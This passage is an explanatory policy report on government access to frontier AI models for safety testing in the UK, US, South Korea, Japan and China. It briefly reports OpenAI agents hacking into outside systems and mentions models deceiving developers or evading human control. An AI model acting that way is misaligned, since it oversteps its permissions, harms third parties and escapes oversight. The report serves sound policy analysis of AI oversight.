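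CEPA attributes this success partly to trust. The institute recruited people from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, who knew how the models worked. If the institute could also impose fines, a company's lawyers might want to approve every conversation, and its engineers might volunteer less.

The usual reply is that a separate regulator could hold the legal power to access models while the institute went on testing by agreement. This would work only if developers believed the two bodies were separate, and they would soon stop believing it if the institute passed every finding to the regulator. Parliament could address this by barring the regulator from fining a company for a weakness it had disclosed voluntarily, unless the company then failed to fix it.

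The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarises a 2024 report recommending that the testing institute stay independent and avoid becoming a regulator. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which have an obvious interest in the question, helped to develop the report. Its advice on the institute is compatible with a statutory access power, as long as another body holds that power. The report also recommended strengthening existing regulators rather than creating a new one for all of AI.

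Access by agreement also saves time, because the institute can begin as soon as a developer offers a model, without the formal steps that the Commission must take. But a country with a statutory power can accept offers too, so it would lose time to formal steps only when a developer refused.

The best argument for agreements is that they can cover models before release, when the EU's power is weakest. A developer that wants help with its safeguards has a reason to show a tester an unfinished model. But a British law could apply earlier than the EU's.

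### The argument for a statutory power

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. MPs were already worried about this in 2024. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report that the institute had been unable to get some models before release, despite what developers had agreed at Bletchley Park. In a UK Parliament press release, the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that held a model back. In September 2026, the institute again went without a model, Mythos 5.1, and the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other new models.

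By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited conversations with the US government, but told reporters that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). His caution is warranted because the institute's access depends on goodwill.

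A British statute requiring access would not help if the US government forbade a company to share a model, as defenders of the voluntary system can point out. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, describes a request. A company can easily agree to a request when it has no legal duty to the UK. If British law required it to provide access, it could tell the White House that agreeing to the request would break that law. American officials would then have to decide whether to turn their request into an order, which they might well do.

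A developer can also set the terms of a test, for example by supplying the model a few days before launch. The institute could fix some of this without legislation by publishing its agreements, with trade secrets removed, and stating in each report how long it had to test the model and what it could not examine. If a developer objected, the institute could report that too. But it still could not make a company give it more time if the company was willing to accept the criticism.

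The same dependence might affect what the institute publishes. Because it needs access to a developer's next model, it has a reason to soften its findings about the current one, or to delay publishing them if the developer asks. There is no public evidence that a developer has blocked or delayed a report. The institute's account of the July runs named Anthropic and OpenAI and embarrassed both companies, as well as the institute itself, which suggests a fair amount of independence. However, outsiders cannot rule out less visible influence while the terms of access remain unpublished. A statutory right to publish would remove most of the doubt.

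The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, has argued for statutory powers since it published *Safety first?* in May 2024. Its July 2026 report adds that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has world-class technical skills but no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If AISI finds a dangerous flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, AISI can do little more than warn ministers or the public.

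Developers have fixed many of the flaws that the AI Security Institute found, but they did so voluntarily. This reliance on developers' choice seems the strongest reason for a statute, because goodwill cannot remove it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and step in when someone identifies a harm. A reserve power of this kind would place little burden on cooperative developers, provided that the regulator left routine testing to the AI Security Institute.

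### UK legislation in December 2026

As of December 2026, the UK has no statutory access power and the government has announced no bill to create one. The government came closer in January 2025. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records its promise to consult shortly on binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing. This footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so it might have given the institute a permanent legal basis without any right to compel developers.

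By July 2025 ministers had become vaguer about statutory powers for the institute. When an MP asked whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 Narayan said that the government could legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

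In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and for a single AI regulator able to enforce them. It found that existing law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. British regulators cannot test a system before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous.

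The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill the same month. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes it as a ban on artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system able to damage British security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict inputs to such systems. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

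The government's own plans are narrower. In October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses, and on reducing the risks AI poses to essential services. As reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would give the government more information about failures but would not give testers access to models.

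In November a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for much more. Its report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, lists the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or forbid a release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable.

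At the end of that month Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he is setting up a cabinet committee on AI and wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, which leaves access voluntary.

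### Models that are not on the UK market

Parliament can legislate for conduct anywhere in the world, so a British statute could in principle cover a model that its developer has not released in the UK. But the courts presume that a law does not apply abroad unless its wording or purpose shows that Parliament meant it to. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2021, after the Serious Fraud Office had ordered KBR, an American engineering company, to produce documents it held outside the UK. The statute behind the order did not mention foreign companies, and the court held that the power did not cover a foreign company with no business in the UK.

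An AI bill would therefore have to state which foreign developers it covers and what connects them to the UK. If it copied the EU and applied only to models on the British market, it would not cover models before release. The November committee wants safeguards to apply during development, so the law would have to be based on the company's connection to the UK rather than the model's.

Under the Bribery Act 2010, a foreign company that carries on part of its business in the UK can be liable for failing to prevent bribery elsewhere. An AI bill could use a similar test, so that a developer selling one model to British customers would have to give the Institute access to its next model too, even if it planned to release that one only in America. The test would most easily cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would not cover a developer with no British business, however dangerous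 its model might be to British computer networks.

A developer could still refuse and keep the model on servers in California. The regulator could then fine it or restrict its sales, as in the EU, but the threat of lost sales would be weaker because the British market is much smaller. Neither penalty would be likely to get the model tested if American law forbade the company to share it.

An agreement with the US government might achieve more in that case. The November committee wants ministers to make model access one of their objectives for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, and to publish those objectives within three months. It adds that ministers should not delay safeguards at home while they negotiate.

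## The United States: federal testing by agreement and state disclosure laws

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test its model. CAISI, the federal testing body, tests models by agreement with their developers, as the British institute does, even though Congress could regulate most of the leading developers directly. Several states have passed laws on advanced models, but these mostly entitle officials to documents and reports.

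### The reporting duty of 2023

For a little over a year, the federal government had a legal claim to information about the most powerful models. President Biden created it in October 2023 by an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training such models or planned to. The companies had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level few if any models had reached at the time.

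A president needs a statute to impose a duty like this, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter for national defence. Like the EU's requests for information under Article 91, the duty let officials see a company's own tests but not run any themselves.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He ended the reporting duty without a vote in Congress. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. A later president could restore the duty by executive order if the Defense Production Act is still in force, and the next could remove it again.

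### From safety institute to CAISI

The voluntary agreements outlasted the order. The US AI Safety Institute had announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the Trump administration kept both the agreements and the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its main role seemed largely unchanged. That is a fair description of its testing work, but the new mandate also gave it an international role.

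The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out CAISI's mandate. CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and "lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also to examine the AI systems of "adversaries" for backdoors and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

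This last instruction is awkward for CAISI because the EU's AI Office, a fellow member of the International Network, regulates American technologies. The words "burdensome and unnecessary" leave some room for cooperation. CAISI could help the AI Office design a better test of hacking skills without supporting any particular use of the AI Act. Giving the office evidence for a fine against an American company would be much harder to justify. That probably reassures developers, and it may make them more open with CAISI than with a body that helped foreign regulators.

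CAISI has no statute of its own, and its mandate is only a statement by a cabinet secretary, which the next secretary can rewrite. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make CAISI harder to close, but CAISI still could not access a model without the developer's consent unless Congress also gave it that power.

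CAISI is also small, and its leadership keeps changing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director in April 2026, but he left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that Burns's ties to Anthropic worried White House officials. The Commission also has to deal with ties to AI companies when it chooses outside experts.

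By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't check either view while the research is unpublished, and foreign governments learn only what the US government decides to share.

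### The agreements in force and the TRAINS taskforce

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

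This access is good, and much of it comes before release. But NIST mentions no notice period, minimum level of access or penalty for a developer that withdraws in its announcement.

Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier developer now took part. However, Meta, which owns Facebook and had built its own large models for years, had not joined. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that on 24 June the White House was still pressing Meta to join. Meta broke no law by staying out.

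CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the government set up in November 2024 to bring together specialists from agencies with security duties. The first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

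Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a new model can take over the control software of a water-treatment plant. Its own staff can run the model and score the attempts. Homeland Security knows which control systems American plants use and how well they are defended. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, knows what foreign hackers can already do without AI. If the model produces a working attack, these agencies can judge whether it gives attackers anything they don't already have.

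The taskforce has no authority over developers. It gives CAISI, a small standards body, knowledge it would otherwise lack, and it gives the security agencies a way to see models through CAISI's agreements. Those agreements allow classified testing, although CAISI's mandate refers to unclassified evaluations. The taskforce may explain how the two fit together, since other agencies could lead the classified part. The drawback for other countries is that the results of tests based on secret American knowledge can also be secret.

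### The executive order of June 2026

In early May, after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, the press reported that the administration was considering compulsory review of new models. But the order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for a new model.

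The order instead sets up a voluntary procedure. Officials develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. A developer could therefore take part and offer only a week of access.

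The order also shifts American testing towards the security agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the procedure, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes some of the reported terms. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's staff would have limited access. Companies that publish their models' weights could not tell whether they were able to take part.

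Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, but hard to justify hiding the length of a review or the rules on who may attend. Without those details, a government in Tokyo or Brussels can't tell how much weight to give an American review of a model.

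Refusing an American agency can also be riskier than refusing a British one, because the US government has other ways to hurt a developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and in June the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A company deciding whether to give CAISI access has to consider the risk of such measures. But neither measure gives a tester the right to access a model, and each needs a separate legal justification, which a court can reject. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian".

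### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a joint document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It is usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred name for AI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of checks:

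- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord does not give any public authority access to anything. Each company chooses its own external auditor, the only outsider who might see a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single test method. The auditor's reports go to the board. An auditor could fulfil the accord's terms by examining the company's monitoring records, without testing the model.

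There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a consumer-protection case for deceiving customers, but the case would concern the advertisement and would not give the government a general right to test the model.

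The accord's signatories, including Trump, accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that only codified these steps would make private audits compulsory for the companies, but CAISI would still have to ask for access.

### Bills that would make federal testing compulsory

The most far-reaching proposal came from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so already has secure computers and staff with security clearances. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. They could not release a model without complying, and the fine for violations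 would be at least $1 million a day.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a statutory access power at least as deep as the EU's, and it would apply before release. The Commission has to pursue a company that refuses access, whereas under the bill a company could not sell its product until it had satisfied the department. Any delay would therefore hurt the company more than the testers.

A newer bill would make the NSA responsible for testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the procedure. Before first releasing a model, or releasing it after substantial changes, the developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days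 to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from agency delays, but it makes the safeguard depend on staffing. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had enough staff to test only three properly, the other two might be released after a hurried review or none.

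Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, but the government compares less well on capacity, at least judging by CAISI's $10 million. Congress would have to fund the testers as well as pass the law. The results would also be harder to publish or share with other countries if an intelligence agency did the testing rather than a standards body.

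Other proposals would give the government new powers, but not necessarily the power to test models. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into outside systems, House members proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials with that power but no right to test would depend on the developer for the evidence they needed to use it. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

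### Prospects after the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the old Congress has not passed expire when the new one meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell will probably chair her committee by then, which would let her decide which bills it takes up.

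Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. If every Democrat voted for compulsory testing, four Republicans would have to join them, which looks possible. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act on AI.

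The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thinks it would be hard to win that many votes without weakening the rules so much that they would be of little use. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

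Supporters could attach a testing requirement to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties are already trying this with limits on chip exports to China. A requirement that assigned the testing to the NSA would fit a defence bill well, so Gottheimer's version may have an advantage over a broader law.

Some other measures have wider support than compulsory testing. Wiblin sees signs of possible supermajorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the president's Super Intelligence Force, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, so its proposals should arrive in early 2027. A law on incident reports or private audits seems more likely in the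 next two years than a federal right to access models.

The new majorities will gain the power to issue subpoenas through committees, which doesn't require the president's signature. Subpoenas are legal orders to produce documents or give evidence, and incoming chairs have promised many of them. A committee could demand a developer's internal test results or CAISI's unpublished reports. But it has no laboratory in which to test a model, so it would face the same limit as the 2023 reporting duty.

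### What the states can demand

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, gives the state documents and incident reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

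SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules in one respect. It requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the AI Act may not cover. But the office can't check these summaries against the models.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts in some circumstances. An agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition, although Congress was worried about this kind of incident in 2026.

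New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law after amendments brought the two closer. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, which is usually sooner than California requires. The reports go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator, which has long supervised powerful companies. The Act does not give the state access to the models.

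Illinois's SB 315 appears to add independent audits to these duties. How much an audit adds to a company's own account depends on what the auditor may examine. An auditor who can run the model without its safeguards might find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, while one who only reads the safety framework and interviews staff can check whether the company follows its own procedures. In either case, the state would rely on the auditor's access and have none of its own.

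A state attorney general who sued a developer could ask the court to order the developer to produce evidence, perhaps including access to the model. Unlike routine testing before release, this would happen only after a suspected violation, and a judge would decide how much to allow.

The state laws help people outside the United States because anyone can read the safety frameworks published under them. An institute in Seoul gets a framework at the same time as an official in Sacramento. California may also pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but SB 53 makes no provision for sending them to foreign authorities.

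The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has turned to the courts. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

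Congress could override the states directly. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines protection against catastrophe as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials would therefore have to argue about a model's benefits as well as its dangers with a developer that knows far more about both.

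Since the elections, Trahan has been reworking the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. California could then keep any stricter duties, and Illinois any stricter audits. The reported changes would not give CAISI or any other federal body a right to test the model itself.

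## Inspection powers in South Korea, Japan and China

South Korean officials may enter an AI company's offices and read its documents. Under Japan's law, companies must cooperate with the government, but there is no penalty for refusing. Chinese inspectors may ask a company to explain how it trained its model, and China is the only one of the three countries that routinely tests chatbots before public release. None of the three laws mentions a model's weights.

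### South Korea: safety reports from the largest developers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces the Act and promotes the country's AI industry. The ministry modelled the Act on the EU's AI Act but made it less strict, according to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park, a law professor in Seoul who has worked with the presidential council on AI, is critical of much of the Korean Act.

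For the most advanced AI, Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the minister. As with the EU's requests for information, the minister sees only the results of the company's own tests.

These duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Park writes that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold and that only a few American ones probably had. He cites estimates of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. South Korea's strictest safety duties therefore applied almost entirely to foreign companies when the Act took effect.

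Those figures are outsiders' guesses, and the ministry may have to rely on a developer to say whether its model exceeds the threshold. Park also doubts that the computing power used in training is still the right measure. A model can now improve its answers by reasoning for longer, so one trained with slightly less computing power could be just as capable and fall outside the duties.

### What Korean inspectors can demand

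Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it receives a complaint or suspects that a company has broken certain duties, including the safety duties. The ministry can require the company to submit relevant materials. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that officials can also enter the company's offices to examine ledgers and documents, and that a parliamentary subcommittee added Article 40 in a single day.

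On paper, South Korea's inspection power under Article 40 goes further than the EU's rules for model providers, which give officials no right to enter a building. In practice, an inspector at an American developer's Korean office would mostly find paperwork, because the office is unlikely to have a copy of the weights. Article 40 also doesn't mention APIs, source code or any other way to run a model. The ministry could argue that weights are "relevant materials" because they are just a large file. The developer could reply that a duty to submit materials does not require it to hand over a working copy of its product. The developer seems to have the better argument, because a legislature that wanted officials to test models would probably have said so, as the EU's did.

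Inspectors can also look into "high-impact" AI, which the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025, English translation by CSET) defines as AI used in areas such as energy, drinking water and medical devices. Companies must keep their safety documents on these systems for five years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, so inspectors would have records to examine. But a general model does not count as high-impact merely because it could help someone attack a water-treatment plant, since the category covers AI that helps run the plant.

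The fines are tiny by the standards of large AI companies. The maximum is 30 million won, which Park converts to about $20,000. The compliance company FairNow, in *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, lists three grounds for a fine:

- failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI
- failing to appoint a local representative
- ignoring a corrective order

The list does not include turning inspectors away. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation and fine it if it disobeys. But the ministry would first have to establish the violation, possibly without the evidence the company had refused to provide.

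### Local representatives and the grace period

A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea may have to appoint a representative there. Park lists four thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- total annual sales of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million)
- annual sales from AI of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users in the last three months of the previous year
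- an earlier fine under the Act

The ministry named OpenAI and Google as companies that would need representatives, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The representative submits the company's safety results to the minister and helps with its other paperwork. The ministry can now serve a demand on someone in South Korea, but this does not make the model easier to inspect, because the representative may be a law firm with no access to it.

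The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. Park adds that during this period the ministry will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. A finding that a model could help someone shut down a power grid might not qualify if nobody had yet used the model that way. No inspection of a leading foreign developer under Article 40 appears to have become public.

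Much of the pressure for leniency came from Korean startups. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports the worry that a single investigation could cripple a small company. The ministry later planned to let officials skip investigations when a complaint was unjustified or they already had enough evidence. The worry is reasonable for a firm of ten people, but it has little bearing on whether officials should be able to inspect OpenAI.

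American companies lobbied too. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government in 2025 to clarify how it would use its investigative powers. Park says that the government considered the American companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and the need to keep access to their technology. The need to keep access is a problem for any inspection regime in a country that imports its most advanced models, since regulators would most want to inspect the companies whose technology the country most needs.

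The law may soon change. According to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, the presidential council has asked for amendments because it considers the regulatory provisions unclear and hard to enforce, and the ministry has begun an early review. Campaign groups want stronger protection for people affected by AI, while Park wants narrower rules that fit each use. As Park describes them, neither proposal centres on giving officials access to models.

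The Act also provides for South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates risks and develops standards. The ministry gave the institute the job of preparing the guideline on the safety duties in Article 32, so it influences how developers test their own models. However, the powers in Article 40 belong to the minister and the ministry's officials. To run its own tests on an American model, the institute has to ask the developer for access, as its British counterpart does.

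### Japan: a duty to cooperate without a penalty

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to develop the AI industry. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says Japan aims to be the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI. The Act doesn't classify models by computing power or risk, and it sets no special duties for the most advanced ones.

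Three articles of Japan's AI law come closest to an inspection power. The official English version is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to use what it learns to guide and advise companies. Article 25 allows the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister, to request help from others.

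Under Article 25, the headquarters can demand little from a company. It may ask ministries, local governments and other public bodies to "submit materials, express opinions, give explanations". It may ask everyone else only for "necessary cooperation", which a developer could provide with a meeting and a slide presentation. It may make this request only when it finds it particularly necessary.

The Act provides no procedure for ordering a model test and no fine for declining one, so an official could do little to make a company that refused take part. The official could still combine the articles to argue that a test is a government measure and that Article 7 therefore obliges the developer to take part. The word "must" supports this reading.

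Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that the government may still publish the name of a business that violates its obligations. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, but it refers to providing information and taking "other necessary measures", which are broad enough to include it. Being named could matter a good deal to a developer that sells to Japanese banks and government offices, but much less to one that sells mostly to individual users.

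In January 2026 Reuters reported that Japan was looking into xAI's chatbot Grok after it produced sexualised images of real people, and that the Cabinet Office had asked X for improvements. Anyone with an account could see that problem, so the officials did not need access to the model. A hidden ability to write malware would be much harder to discover with only an account.

The Act does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in early 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The Act therefore gives the institute no right to test anything, but the institute can test models by agreement and publish guides for companies that want to test their own.

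The agency that hosts the institute is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of public body that Article 25 covers. The headquarters may therefore ask the agency to submit materials, which might include the institute's findings on a model. The headquarters might learn more about a model this way than by asking the model's developer. A foreign company negotiating a test with the institute would benefit from agreeing in advance on what the institute may pass on to ministers.

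A supplementary article requires the Japanese government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The government could use this review to tighten the Act, for example by adding inspection powers if they have worked in other countries.

### China: testing before launch

China has no general law on AI, and Park thinks it is unlikely to adopt one. Instead, it regulates particular uses. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August.

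The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the Chinese public. The EU's rules also depend mainly on what a company puts on the market.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This wording is vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. The filing system comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company describes its algorithm and submits its own assessment of it. For generative AI, the authorities test the service before they accept the filing, which makes the filing closer to a licence.

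The *Financial Times* described these tests in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a CAC team had audited the company in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time, was given no clear explanation, and passed only after months of adjustments. The CAC said that 302 generative AI services had completed their filings by the end of 2024. China has a much longer record of compulsory testing than the EU, South Korea or Japan.

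China's tests mainly concern what a model says. Under a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A foreign institute worried about cyberattacks would learn very little from a pass, because a model that avoids every forbidden political topic could still be very good at breaking into networks.

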